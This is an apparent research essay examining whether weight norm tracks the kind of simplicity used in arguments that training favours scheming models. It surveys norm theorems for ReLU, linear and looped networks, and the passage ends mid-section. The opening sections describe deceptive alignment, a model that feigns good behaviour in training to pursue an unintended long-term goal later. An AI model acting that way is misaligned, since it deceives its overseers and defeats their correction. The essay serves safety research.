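# Is weight norm a sound proxy for simplicity in arguments about which goals training selects?

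## The argument that training favours models with simple goals

The weight norm of a neural network is a single number that measures the overall size of its weights. People who train networks usually keep it small because networks with small weights tend to do better on new data. One explanation is that small weights go along with simple solutions. In AI safety, some writers argue that training favours simple models, and that the simplest models have goals their developers never intended. Measurements of weight norm bear on that argument only if the norm tracks the kind of simplicity the argument relies on.

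A network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training sets the weights, and the standard method is gradient descent. A program measures the network's loss, which is its error on a batch of examples, and calculates which small change to each weight would lower it. The program makes all those changes at once, then repeats the process. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), picks the batches at random. For a system that acts in a game or on a computer, the program raises a reward instead of lowering a loss. Nobody designs the algorithm that training produces, and it is very hard to work out from the finished weights.

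The training data rarely determine which algorithm a model learns. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives an example in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk. A classifier is trained on blue figures of one shape and red figures of another, then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. A classifier that sorts by colour and one that sorts by shape would both score perfectly in training but disagree on every new image. Hubinger reports that in practice the network always learns colour. Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour one solution over another that fits the data equally well.

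Two goals can likewise produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a gold coin, with the coin always at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to run to the right. Running right always reached the coin on those levels, so the difference between the two goals showed only when the coin was somewhere else. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a model that behaved as intended in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

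Developers can fix the CoinRun agent by moving the coin around during training. Hubinger worries about cases where this kind of fix no longer works. Suppose the training environments are so varied that a model has to understand exactly what its developers want in order to do well. The model could still have a different goal, such as getting gold coins over the very long run, and work out that the best way to achieve it is to behave well now and pursue it later, when it has the power to. This is called scheming, or deceptive alignment. During training, a schemer behaves the same way as a model that really has the intended goal, so Hubinger thinks that which one training produces depends on inductive bias.

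### Hubinger's sum

Hubinger thinks researchers understand inductive bias poorly, so he analyses two scenarios. Under high path dependence, the result of training depends on the particular route it takes, and two runs of the same setup can produce quite different models. Under low path dependence, similar runs all converge on essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence when he gave the talk. He expects deception in both scenarios, but his argument relies on simplicity only under low path dependence. Under high path dependence, he relies on the claim that scheming is a short and easy change for gradient descent to make, so even a complete refutation of the simplicity argument would not affect that part of his case.

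His candidate models all know what the developers want, but they differ in why they do it. He borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, about three people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already wants what God wants. Luther follows it because he has resolved to find out what it requires and do it. Pascal would rather do mathematics, but follows it to stay out of Hell. The model like Jesus has the intended goal built in, the model like Luther has a pointer to wherever the developers' wishes can be found, and the model like Pascal schemes.

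To compare them, Hubinger treats a model as a world model (what it knows about how things work), an optimization procedure (the machinery that finds ways to reach a goal) and the goal itself. Complexity adds up across the parts:

$$C(\text{model}) \approx C(\text{world model}) + C(\text{optimization procedure}) + C(\text{goal})$$

Every candidate has to do well on the same hard tasks, so he assumes they all have the same world model and optimization procedure. These shared parts cancel when we subtract one candidate's complexity from another's, leaving only the difference in complexity between their goals.

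He then represents each class by its simplest member. A model with the intended goal built in has to contain a full specification of what the developers want. A model with a pointer can be somewhat simpler, since it needs only the simplest pointer that always picks out the right thing. A schemer needs only the simplest possible long-term goal, such as making stamps or paperclips. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, the first two models become more complex, while the schemer does not. For a complicated enough training objective, the schemer is the simplest of the three.

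Hubinger offers the sum as a simplified picture to reason with, and doesn't believe real models divide up this neatly. A questioner at the talk asked whether a schemer isn't more complex, since it needs its own goal and also a model of the training process. Hubinger answered that the extra reasoning happens when the model runs, so it takes computing time but doesn't make the algorithm longer. He grants that this makes schemers slower, and that a bias toward fast algorithms would make training less likely to select them. But he expects developers to move away from such a bias, because models chosen that way generalize poorly.

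In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a long report on how likely scheming is, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith restates and improves the argument. Every candidate model has to understand what the developers want, so they all already have that concept. They can still differ in how much information it takes to point their motivation at a particular concept in their world model. Carlsmith pictures a database of concepts, with the intended goal stored at entry 12,634 and reward at entry 35,364. Very many goals would motivate scheming, and if even one of them is among the first hundred entries, pointing to it takes fewer digits. Carlsmith thinks this is probably the best version of the argument, though he suspects the difference in simplicity is tiny.

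### What "simple" could mean

Hubinger describes simplicity as how hard it is to specify an algorithm in the weights, and then almost immediately as the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. Carlsmith distinguishes the two. Re-writing simplicity depends on how long the program is when the network's algorithm is written out in a language like Python. An algorithm has more parameter simplicity the fewer of the network's parameters it takes up.

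Program length and network size can diverge considerably. A loop keeps a program short because the programmer writes the body once and the computer runs it a thousand times. A basic feed-forward network uses each weight only once per pass, so it has to implement every round of the loop separately, in different weights, as a commenter on Hubinger's (2019) post *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out. Three lines of Python can therefore require a very large number of parameters.

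Carlsmith warns against another usage, which he calls trivial simplicity, where "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". If any of a thousand townspeople might be the murderer, then "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". In this sense, "training favours simple models" means only that training favours the models it favours. This mistake is easy to make. Hubinger's 2019 post starts from double descent, the finding that once networks are large enough to fit their training data perfectly, making them even larger improves their performance on new data. He infers that the larger networks are simpler, arguing that Occam's razor implies that when two hypotheses fit equally well, the one that generalizes better is simpler. That may be right, but it infers simplicity from good generalization, and a skeptic will want a measure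 of simplicity that doesn't presuppose the answer.

The formal counterpart of re-writing simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. As *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) defines it, the Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$. Length in which language, though? A theorem limits how much the choice can matter. If $U$ and $V$ are two universal programming languages, then

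$$K_U(f) \le K_V(f) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Given the shortest program in $V$, one can always put the interpreter in front of it and run the pair in $U$. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $f$, so for functions of enormous complexity the choice of language makes hardly any proportional difference.

That is less reassuring for Hubinger's comparison. The candidates share nearly everything, so the argument depends on the difference in their complexity, which may be far smaller than $c$. Carlsmith says he can't tell when such constants matter to this kind of analysis. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, calls the dependence on a language the main limitation of the theory of prediction based on program length, since with finite data one can pick a language to suit any notion of simplicity. In a language with a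 one-letter command for "what the developers intended", for example, the intended goal is about as simple as a goal can be. Dismissing that language as contrived presupposes some standard for which languages are natural.

 Carlsmith calls the belief in such a standard "simplicity realism", and he declines to assume it.

Carlsmith also separates two ways in which simplicity could affect what training produces. First, a simpler goal could raise reward by using fewer parameters, which frees the rest for other work. Second, training could favour simplicity in addition to reward, so that of two models with equal reward the simpler one tends to win. Carlsmith connects the second possibility to inductive bias but finds the first more compelling. Weight norm fits the first poorly. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, whether or not this improves the score, and spare capacity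 depends on how many parameters a goal uses, not on their size. An argument based on weight norm therefore depends mostly on the second possibility.

### The inference in four links

No procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity in general, and nobody knows how to count the parameters that a goal occupies in a large network. Anyone who wants evidence for the simplicity argument has to measure something else and connect it to simplicity. With that addition the inference has four links:

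1. Training favours networks with low values of some measurable quantity.
2. A network with a low value of that quantity is a simple model.
3. A simple model has a simple goal.
4. The simplest goals are unintended ones.

Hubinger uses his sum to argue from simple models to simple goals, and his comparison of paperclips with the developers' full wishes to argue that the simplest goals are unintended. He treats it as almost certain that training favours simplicity at all, while Carlsmith mostly supposes this to see what would follow. With a measurable proxy for simplicity, researchers can split this supposition into two claims and check them separately: that training lowers the proxy, and that the proxy tracks simplicity. Candidates include weight norm, flatness (how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly), the length of a code that transmits the model, and the share of weight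 space that a function occupies.

The argument needs "simple" to mean the same thing at every step. If low weight norm makes functions smooth, but stamps count as a simple goal because "stamps" is short to write, then the argument is missing a step that links smooth functions to goals with short descriptions, even if the evidence for the other steps is good.

The comparison is also narrow. Hubinger's candidates perform equally well and know the same things, so weight norm has to rank networks that differ in their goals and almost nothing else. There is evidence that networks that memorize their training data have larger norms than networks that learn a general rule. This gives the proxy some support, but a schemer and an honest model have both learned the general rule, so it doesn't show that weight norm can distinguish them.

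A flawed step in the simplicity argument wouldn't show that scheming is unlikely. The counting argument, which Carlsmith treats separately, is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, and it doesn't depend on simplicity.

### How weight norm entered the debate

Hubinger makes his argument in terms of code length, and Carlsmith in terms of both code length and parameters. Commenters introduced weight norm as an objection.

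A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* complained that people in machine learning use "simple" to mean both smooth, so that small changes in the input make only small changes in the output, and short to describe. A random walk with small steps never jumps but takes a long list of steps to describe, while a tall square wave jumps but can be described in one line. The commenter wrote that L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared weight norm, makes a model smoother without shortening its description, and that storing the weights at lower precision does the reverse. The commenter knew of no argument that the two properties should go together.

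In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (August 2022), Ivan Vendrov disputed a claim related to Hubinger's. The claim was that training will produce networks that search internally for good plans, because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact substitute for a long list of behaviours. Vendrov argued that short programs have this advantage only when computation is unlimited. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow to be useful. Gradient descent works within a fixed amount of computation, and Vendrov added in the comments that it selects for low L2 norm within that limit.

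Vladimir Nesov replied that training favours behaviours with short descriptions without gradient descent having to handle the descriptions. He argued that such behaviours fill more of weight space, so training, which starts from a random point in that space, tends to end up at one of them. Vendrov asked what the short description of GPT-3 was supposed to be. Nesov said that "short" was relative, and that each additional detail in a network's behaviour makes that network less likely to arise. Vendrov said they disagreed on this point. He held that gradient descent generalizes because it finds functions of low norm, whatever the length of their descriptions.

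Vendrov also gave a counterexample in which the model is a single $N \times N$ matrix of weights. In general, the shortest description of what this model does is the matrix itself. Matrices with no inverse might count as simpler, but a random matrix almost certainly has one, so the bias toward short descriptions is negligible. The example shows that Nesov's claim needs some assumption about the architecture, but it doesn't show that deep networks fail to meet that assumption.

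In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) stated the volume argument in terms of parameters. If a policy needs fewer parameters, more are free to vary, so the policy fills more of weight space. Vendrov objected that developers should then be able to compress GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that free directions in weight space need not line up with individual weights, so a network can have many free directions even if no single weight can be deleted. That seems right, and it greatly weakens Vendrov's objection.

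Bushnaq's other reply is more relevant here. He said he had some mathematical hints that low norm and short description might be roughly equivalent. The low-loss region around a solution is broader when the network computes fewer independent features and when those features are smaller. If a penalty on the L2 norm discourages the parts of a network from passing information to each other, it should push toward fewer features. Bushnaq thought this looked like a measure of complexity, but he was unsure whether it was Kolmogorov complexity and had not yet formalized the link to information passing. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the pressures toward low norm and short description would be a crux.

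Vendrov switches between the norm of a function and the norm of the weights that compute it. These are different quantities, and many settings of the weights can compute the same function. Musat has since proved an equivalence of the kind Bushnaq hoped for in an idealized class of networks. It concerns the smallest weight norm with which any network in the class can compute a given function.

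## What a weight norm measures

The smallest norm in Musat's theorem is a property of a function, but measuring a trained model gives the norm of one particular set of weights. The two can differ greatly, so anyone who claims that low norm means simplicity has to say whether they mean the function's smallest norm or the norm of the trained weights.

### Four norms

The plain weight norm, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay penalizes its square. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this norm with three alternatives.

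To compute the path norm, take every route from an input to an output, multiply the weights along it, and square the product. The path norm is the square root of the sum over all routes:

$$\text{path norm} = \Big(\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{i \in \text{path}} w_i^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. In the networks discussed below, the product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on how steeply the output can change with the input.

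Cheng and colleagues compute the function norm from a classifier's outputs, without using its weights. They run the classifier on a fixed set of reference inputs and record its score for each class. Adding the same amount to every class's score for an input leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so they subtract each input's average score from its class scores. The function norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these differences.

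### Rescaling the weights

Most of the theory concerns networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called the bias, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the total grows tenfold, so does the output.

Take a network with one unit, an incoming weight of 1, an outgoing weight of 1 and no bias. Its squared norm is 2. Now multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10. The network gives the same output as before for every input, but its squared norm is $10^2 + 0.1^2 = 100.01$. A factor of a million would work just as well. (The same rescaling also changes how flat the loss is around the weights.)

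Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weights by 0.1 doesn't change the path norm, since $10 \times 0.1 = 1$. Cheng and colleagues list the product of spectral norms as unaffected by rescaling. That is right if we multiply a whole layer by some factor and divide the next layer by it, but rescaling a single unit can change the product. In a network with one input, two hidden units, one output and every weight equal to 1, each layer has a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, so the product is 2. Rescaling one of the hidden units by 10 raises the product to 10.1. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) prove in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* that a closely related product of layer norms can be arbitrarily large in a network whose path norm is zero.

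Like rescaling, adding units to a network can change its weights without changing its function. If two added units are identical except that one has an outgoing weight of 1 and the other −1, their contributions cancel. The function stays the same, but the path norm goes up.

| | Rescaling one unit | Rescaling a whole layer | Adding units that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | changes | changes | changes |
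| Product of spectral norms | changes | same | changes |
| Path norm | same | same | changes |
| Function norm | same | same | same |

Only the function norm is determined entirely by the function and the reference inputs. But it is an odd measure of complexity, because a classifier that answers "cat" to every input with great confidence has a large function norm, even though it is about as simple as a classifier can be.

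The weight norm of a bias-free classifier can also be made as small as one likes without changing its decisions, because dividing every weight by the same number greater than one shrinks the scores but doesn't change which class scores highest. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) deals with this by comparing norms relative to the margin, the gap between the correct class's score and the best of the others.

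### From the weights to the function

The obvious repair for rescaling is to take the best case. Suppose a unit has a positive incoming weight $a$ and a positive outgoing weight $b$. The function depends only on the product $ab$, and

$$a^2 + b^2 = (a-b)^2 + 2ab.$$

Rescaling can't change the last term, and the first is zero when the two weights are equal. So the squared norm is smallest when the unit is balanced, where it equals $2ab$. In the example above, the original network was already balanced, and the rescaling added $(10-0.1)^2 = 98.01$ to the squared norm without changing the network's function.

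A unit with several inputs works the same way, with the length of its incoming weight vector in place of $a$. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, use this to rewrite the squared norm of a whole two-layer network, meaning one with a single hidden layer. After balancing, half the squared norm equals the size of each hidden unit's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector, summed over all hidden units.

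Because rescaling isn't the only freedom, the general definition takes the minimum over every set of weights that computes the function $f$:

$$R(f) = \min\{\|w\|^2 : \text{the network with weights } w \text{ computes } f\}$$

*Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks* (Dai, Karzand and Srebro, 2021) defines a function's representation cost as the smallest squared weight norm with which a given architecture can implement it. This cost depends on the function and the architecture, not on any one trained network.

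A penalty on the weights can act as a penalty on functions. All the weights that compute $f$ have the same loss, so minimizing the loss plus a multiple of $\|w\|^2$ selects those with the smallest norm. This is equivalent to minimizing, over functions, the loss plus the same multiple of $R(f)$, the smallest $\|w\|^2$ among weights that compute $f$. Weight decay can thus favour some functions over others, even though we can learn little about an arbitrary network's function from its norm. This assumes that training finds the minimum, which it may not do in practice.

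### Two-layer networks and total bending

What does $R(f)$ measure? Savarese and colleagues answered this exactly for two-layer ReLU networks with one input, one output and as many units as needed. They count half the squared norm and leave the biases out. The smallest cost of approximating $f$ arbitrarily well is

$$\overline{R}(f) = \max\left(\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} |f''(x)|\,dx,\ \ |f'(-\infty) + f'(+\infty)|\right).$$

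Here $f'$ is the slope of the function and $f''$ is the rate at which the slope changes. For a function made of straight pieces, the integral adds up the sizes of the slope changes at the kinks. A ReLU unit is flat on one side of a threshold and sloped on the other, so it adds one kink. The size of that kink is the absolute value of the incoming weight times the outgoing weight, which is also the unit's contribution to the weight norm once the unit is balanced.

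The second term covers functions with steep ends and few kinks. The line $f(x) = x$ has no kinks, but a network needs two units facing opposite ways to produce it. The line's slope is 1 at both ends, so the formula gives a value of 2.

For this architecture, then, a function with a low minimum norm has little total bending, however that bending is spread out. Savarese and colleagues trained networks with 20 and 100 units to fit the same ten points, with a slight penalty on the norm. Joining the points with straight lines gives the lowest possible norm, 4.35. Both networks also reached 4.35, but with different functions, because a gradual turn adds no more to the norm than an abrupt one. By the same formula, a single kink of size 1 adds as much as a thousand kinks of size 0.001 at random positions, although a program for the function with a thousand kinks would have to list all their positions.

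When the function has more inputs, the smallest norm still depends on the function's derivatives, though of higher order. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie, Soudry and Srebro, 2019) derives the formula.

### Linear networks and rank

A linear network has no ReLU. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so the whole network computes a single matrix $\beta$, however many layers it has. Extra layers add no new functions, but they do change the costs. For a fully connected network with $d$ sufficiently wide layers, Dai and colleagues show that

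$$R(\beta) = d \sum_i \sigma_i^{2/d},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the positive singular values of $\beta$, the factors by which it stretches along perpendicular directions. The number of them is the rank of the matrix. As $d$ grows, every $\sigma_i^{2/d}$ approaches 1, and the sum approaches the rank.

Weight norm can rank the same two functions differently depending on the number of layers. Suppose one matrix stretches a single direction by 100 and sends all the others to zero, while a second matrix leaves ten directions unchanged and sends the rest to zero. In a two-layer linear network, the smallest sum of squared weights that implements the first matrix is 200, compared with 20 for the second. With four layers, the sum is 40 for both. With ten layers, it is about 25 for the first and 100 for the second.

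The smallest weight norm needed to represent a function also depends on the type of layer. In a fully connected linear network with one output, this norm increases with the ordinary length of the vector $\beta$, whatever the network's depth. The ordering of functions is different in a convolutional network, which slides the same filter across its input. Dai and colleagues found that when the filters are as wide as the input and there is more than one layer, functions built from few frequencies tend to need a smaller norm.

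Low rank resembles what Carlsmith calls parameter simplicity, because an $n \times n$ matrix of rank $r$ needs only about $2nr$ numbers instead of $n^2$. But rank is a poor guide to program length. The 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, has the highest possible rank, yet one line of code produces it. Multiplying a column of 1,000 random numbers by a row of 1,000 random numbers gives a matrix of rank one, but a program for it has to contain both lists.

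### A short program with a large norm

Weight norm and program length can differ greatly. One example is a triangle wave that has 1,000 teeth of height 1 between 0 and 1 and is zero everywhere else. A very short program can produce it by repeating a simple rise and fall a thousand times.

Each tooth is 1/1,000 wide, so the wave climbs from 0 to 1 in a distance of 1/2,000. Its slope is 2,000 on the way up and −2,000 on the way down, so it changes by 4,000 at each turning point. The 1,999 turning points inside the interval contribute 7,996,000, and the kinks at the two ends add 2,000 each, for a total slope change of 8 million.

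An irregular curve that starts out flat and has ten kinks of size 1, at random positions, has a total slope change of 10. A program for it has to record the ten positions and whether the curve turns up or down at each, so to any reasonable precision it is longer than the program for the wave. Yet in a wide two-layer network, the wave needs a weight norm of 4,000, while the irregular curve needs only about 4.5. The squared norm is 800,000 times as large for the wave.

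Interpreting "low norm" as "short program" therefore requires a different architecture. In this one, low norm means something close to "smooth", as the commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* suspected.

### What depth changes

Two-layer networks are a bad place to look for short programs, because they have no way of applying an operation to its own output. Deeper networks do. The standard example, due to the computer scientist Matus Telgarsky, uses the tent map, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 over the second half. Between 0 and 1 it takes two ReLU units:

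$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

Applying the map twice gives two teeth, because the first tent sweeps through the whole interval once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further application doubles the number of teeth. Eleven applications give 1,024 teeth, and a network with eleven hidden layers of two units each can carry them out with a squared norm of 422, again leaving out the biases. A two-layer network needs a squared norm of almost 17 million for the same wave. To get from a thousand teeth to a million, the deep network needs ten more layers, which add 400 to its squared norm. The deep network's squared norm therefore grows with the number of doublings, much as the program's length grows with the number of digits in "1,000,000".

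The effect of depth on the norm matters beyond the triangle-wave example. *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues, 2024) gives a family of functions that three-layer networks can approximate with a norm that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, while two-layer networks need an exponentially large norm. The paper also shows that some functions take exponentially many examples to learn with a norm penalty on two layers but only polynomially many with three, and that the reverse never happens.

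Ongie and colleagues found that a pyramid-shaped function of two or more inputs needs an infinite weight norm in a two-layer network but only a finite one in a three-layer network. No constant bounds the difference between these two architectures, whereas the length of the shortest program for a given output differs between two programming languages by at most a constant.

The comparison between 422 and 17 million needs care, because Parkinson and colleagues warn that the norms required at different depths aren't directly comparable. The result depends on how one combines the layers. A fairer comparison puts both curves into the same deep network. The wave has a slope of 2,048, and no slope can exceed the product of the spectral norms. With twelve layers of weights, a slope that steep requires a squared norm of at least 42. The irregular curve with ten kinks needs no more than 34, if the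 first hidden layer makes the kinks and the later layers pass the result along. Depth greatly shrinks the gap, but in this example the wave, which has the shorter program, still requires the larger norm.

A small experiment by Savarese and colleagues also suggests that depth may matter less in practice than it can in principle. They fitted networks with two, three and four hidden layers to the same ten points as before, and each network still learned a function with the lowest two-layer cost. The experiment used only ten points on a line, so it is limited evidence.

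For deep ReLU networks in general, there is no formula as explicit as the one for total bending. However, Ongie and Parhi (2026) showed in *Representation Costs in Data Science* that, with more than two layers and at least two inputs and two outputs, the average of two functions can require a larger weight norm than either of them. This can happen in linear networks because averaging two matrices can increase the rank. A matrix that keeps only the first coordinate has rank one, as does one that keeps only the second, but their average has rank two.

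### Depth under the path norm

The advantage of depth also depends on which norm we use. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) study a version of the path norm that adds absolute values instead of squares, and assign each function the smallest norm of any network that computes it. For ReLU functions of one input on a bounded interval, they prove that using more than two layers lowers this value by at most a factor of two. So for the wave with 1,024 teeth, the value is at least 4 million at every depth.

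The two norms disagree because amplification compounds across layers. Doubling every weight in a bias-free network with twelve layers of weights multiplies both the output and the path norm by 4,096, but only quadruples the squared L2 norm. The triangle wave needs this amplification, because repeatedly applying a tent half as high produces no new teeth. Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that many of the known advantages of depth come from amplification that adds little to the squared L2 norm, rather than from applying the ReLU repeatedly.

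Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so the L2 figures are the relevant ones in an argument about weight decay, and they show that depth does let a network represent the wave with a low norm. The path norm is attractive because rescaling doesn't affect it, but anyone who switches to it for that reason gives up most of the reply that appeals to depth.

Even under the L2 norm, a deep network differs somewhat from a program with a loop. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes the economy of the deep construction to its reuse of one small module. But a feed-forward network needs a new set of weights for each round of a loop, and every set adds to the norm. A looped network reuses the same weights, so the module would add to its norm only once.

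## Theorems linking the smallest norm to program length

Musat proves that, for looped networks, the smallest norm rises and falls with program length. This result is the strongest support for the idea that a low norm indicates a simple model.

Musat's network is a looped transformer, meaning that it applies a single transformer block repeatedly. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in its input. Within a block, an attention layer copies information between positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Musat's network gains a blank position after each pass through the block, so its memory grows for as long as it runs. It outputs symbols one at a time until it halts. The network can be any width, but every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step $\delta$, such as 0.1, up to some maximum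 size.

Let $f$ be a function from strings to strings that some program computes, halting on every input. Then

$$\min_{\theta \text{ computes } f} \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\delta^2} \;\sim\; \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)} \qquad \text{as } K(f) \to \infty.$$

The left side is the smallest squared norm of any such network that computes $f$, in units of $\delta^2$. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1. Dividing by the logarithm changes the scale but preserves the order, so if the shortest program for one function is much longer than the shortest program for another, the first function also requires a much larger norm, provided both programs are long enough.

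### Turning a network into a program

In the first half of the proof, Musat turns a network into a short program. The program consists of a fixed-length simulator for looped transformers and a list of the network's non-zero weights. He also deletes neurons that receive only zero weights, because they do nothing. If $N$ weights are non-zero, at most about $N$ neurons remain, however wide the original network was.

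Each weight on the list needs an address and a value. Writing out both its row and its column would take about $2\log_2 N$ bits. Musat halves this by listing the weights row by row. Recording how many weights each row contains takes only a few bits per weight, and each weight then needs just its column, which takes $\log_2 N$ bits. The values take few bits because the grid allows only a fixed number of them. For 50,000 non-zero weights, the addresses take about 780,000 bits.

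Every non-zero weight adds at least $\delta^2$ to the squared norm, so a network with a low norm has few non-zero weights, and a short program can compute its function. This half of the proof applies to every network of this kind, even if its norm is far above the smallest possible. The converse fails for individual networks, since a wasteful network can have a very large norm and still compute a simple function.

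### Storing a program in a network

For the other half, Musat needs a network that runs a given program with as few non-zero weights as possible. A weight's position can encode more bits than its value, which is limited to a fixed number. A single non-zero entry in a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can be in any of a million positions, so its position can encode about 20 bits.

Musat stores the program in a $b \times b$ matrix in which $k$ entries equal $\delta$ and the rest are zero. The number of possible patterns is

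$$\binom{b^2}{k} \ge \left(\frac{b^2}{k}\right)^k,$$

so the matrix can hold at least $k \log_2(b^2/k)$ bits. The matrix should have many more places than non-zero entries, so that each position carries a lot of information. But it shouldn't be too large, because the part of the network that reads it needs about $11b$ non-zero weights of its own.

The network reads one entry per round, using one pointer for the current row and another for the current column. Multiplying the matrix by the column pointer picks out the current column. The network then subtracts $\delta$ from every entry in that column and adds it back in the current row. Outside the current row, each entry is now either 0 or $-\delta$. A ReLU turns both into 0 and leaves the current row's entry unchanged. The pointers then move to the next entry.

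The network writes the entries into its context as it reads them. Once the context holds the whole pattern, a fixed interpreter decodes it into the program and runs it. The interpreter simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with the context as its tape. Attention fetches the contents of neighbouring cells, and the feed-forward layer applies the machine's rules. The interpreter adds the same amount to the norm for every program.

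The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so at leading order a million-bit program needs 1,000,000/20 = 50,000 non-zero weights. The two halves of the proof give the same leading-order count because it takes about $\log_2 K$ bits to describe each non-zero weight in a network, and each one can store about that many bits of a program.

This resolves the problem that the triangle wave posed for two-layer networks. A short program can compute the wave, so a looped network with a modest norm can produce its values, written as strings of digits. A network that produces a curve with kinks at random positions must store those positions in its weights, so with enough kinks it needs a larger norm than a network that produces the wave.

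The theorem also links Carlsmith's re-writing simplicity and parameter simplicity in looped networks, where the smallest number of non-zero weights closely follows the length of the shortest program. In ordinary networks, the two kinds of simplicity can differ widely.

### Prediction and compression

If a network fits its training data and has a short description, that limits how badly it can do on new data. A function that gets a fraction $r$ of new cases wrong has a chance of $(1-r)^n$, which is at most $e^{-rn}$, of fitting $n$ random training examples perfectly. There are at most $2^L$ functions with descriptions of $L$ bits, so the chance that any of them with an error rate of at least $r$ fits all the data is at most $2^L e^{-rn}$. This bound is tiny once $n$ is well above $L/r$.

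Musat applies a standard bound of this type to the description in his proof. Write $S$ for $\|\theta\|^2/\delta^2$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, every network that fits the training data perfectly and always halts satisfies

$$\text{error rate} < \frac{S \log_2 S + C S + \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n},$$

where $C$ is a constant. With $S = 50{,}000$ and ten million examples, the first term comes to about 8%. With fewer than 780,000 examples, it is above 100% and the bound is empty.

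The bound depends on the norm, not the total number of weights, so it can apply to a network large enough to memorize random labels. It also holds regardless of how training found the network.

Musat's other application concerns weight decay. One way to transmit the training data is to send a program and the extra bits needed to correct its predictions. The best program minimizes the total length. Training with weight decay minimizes a similar sum, the loss plus $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. Musat proves that, if $\lambda$ is set correctly, the network that minimizes this sum gives a total code length whose ratio to the shortest possible one approaches 1 as the tasks become more complex.

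The right setting for $\lambda$ is about $(\log_2 B)/\delta^2$, where $B$ is the best possible total length in bits. If $B$ is a million, each weight of size $\delta$ adds about 20 to the objective, which is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit its address. Nobody knows $B$ in advance, but a rough guess is enough because only its logarithm matters. Guessing ten million would add about 23 per weight instead of 20.

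This result is strong, but it concerns only the total length of the code. Two functions with total code lengths of 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 bits compress the data almost equally well but could behave very differently on new inputs, and the result doesn't determine which of them the network would compute.

### Circuits and logical formulas

Other theorems cover networks without loops, where the norm matches something other than program length. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds its output to a running total. He compares them with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and asks how many gates it takes to approximate a function to within error $\epsilon$.

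He doesn't use the plain weight norm. His starting point is to weight each parameter by how strongly it affects the output:

$$R_{\text{lin}}(\theta) = \sum_i |\theta_i| \left\| \frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta_i} \right\|$$

Rescaling a ReLU unit doesn't change this sum, because if a weight grows tenfold and the function stays the same, the output becomes a tenth as sensitive to that weight. His theorem uses a related but more complicated measure. When that measure has a low value $R$, one can delete all but about $R^2/\epsilon^2$ of the connections and change the output by no more than $\epsilon$, so a fairly small circuit can compute approximately the same function. Conversely, he builds ResNets with low values of the measure from small circuits.

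Translating a circuit into a ResNet and back could square the number of gates, so minimizing $R$ instead of circuit size might produce a circuit with a trillion gates when a million would suffice. Jacot suspects that such large increases occur only for rather irregular functions. His measure also depends on smoothness as well as circuit size. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 needs very few gates, but no network with a finite value of $R$ can compute it exactly.

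Circuit size also differs from program length. A circuit needs new gates for every step of a computation, so a short program that runs for a long time may require a very large circuit. Jacot expects small circuits to be a worse guide than short programs on tasks that such programs solve.

Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), presents an exact result that he obtained with Seier and other colleagues for much simpler networks. These networks have two layers and take inputs of zeros and ones, and every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit acts as a clause. For example, a weight of 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$ gives "$x_1$ and not $x_2$". The output layer joins the clauses with "or" and can negate the whole formula.

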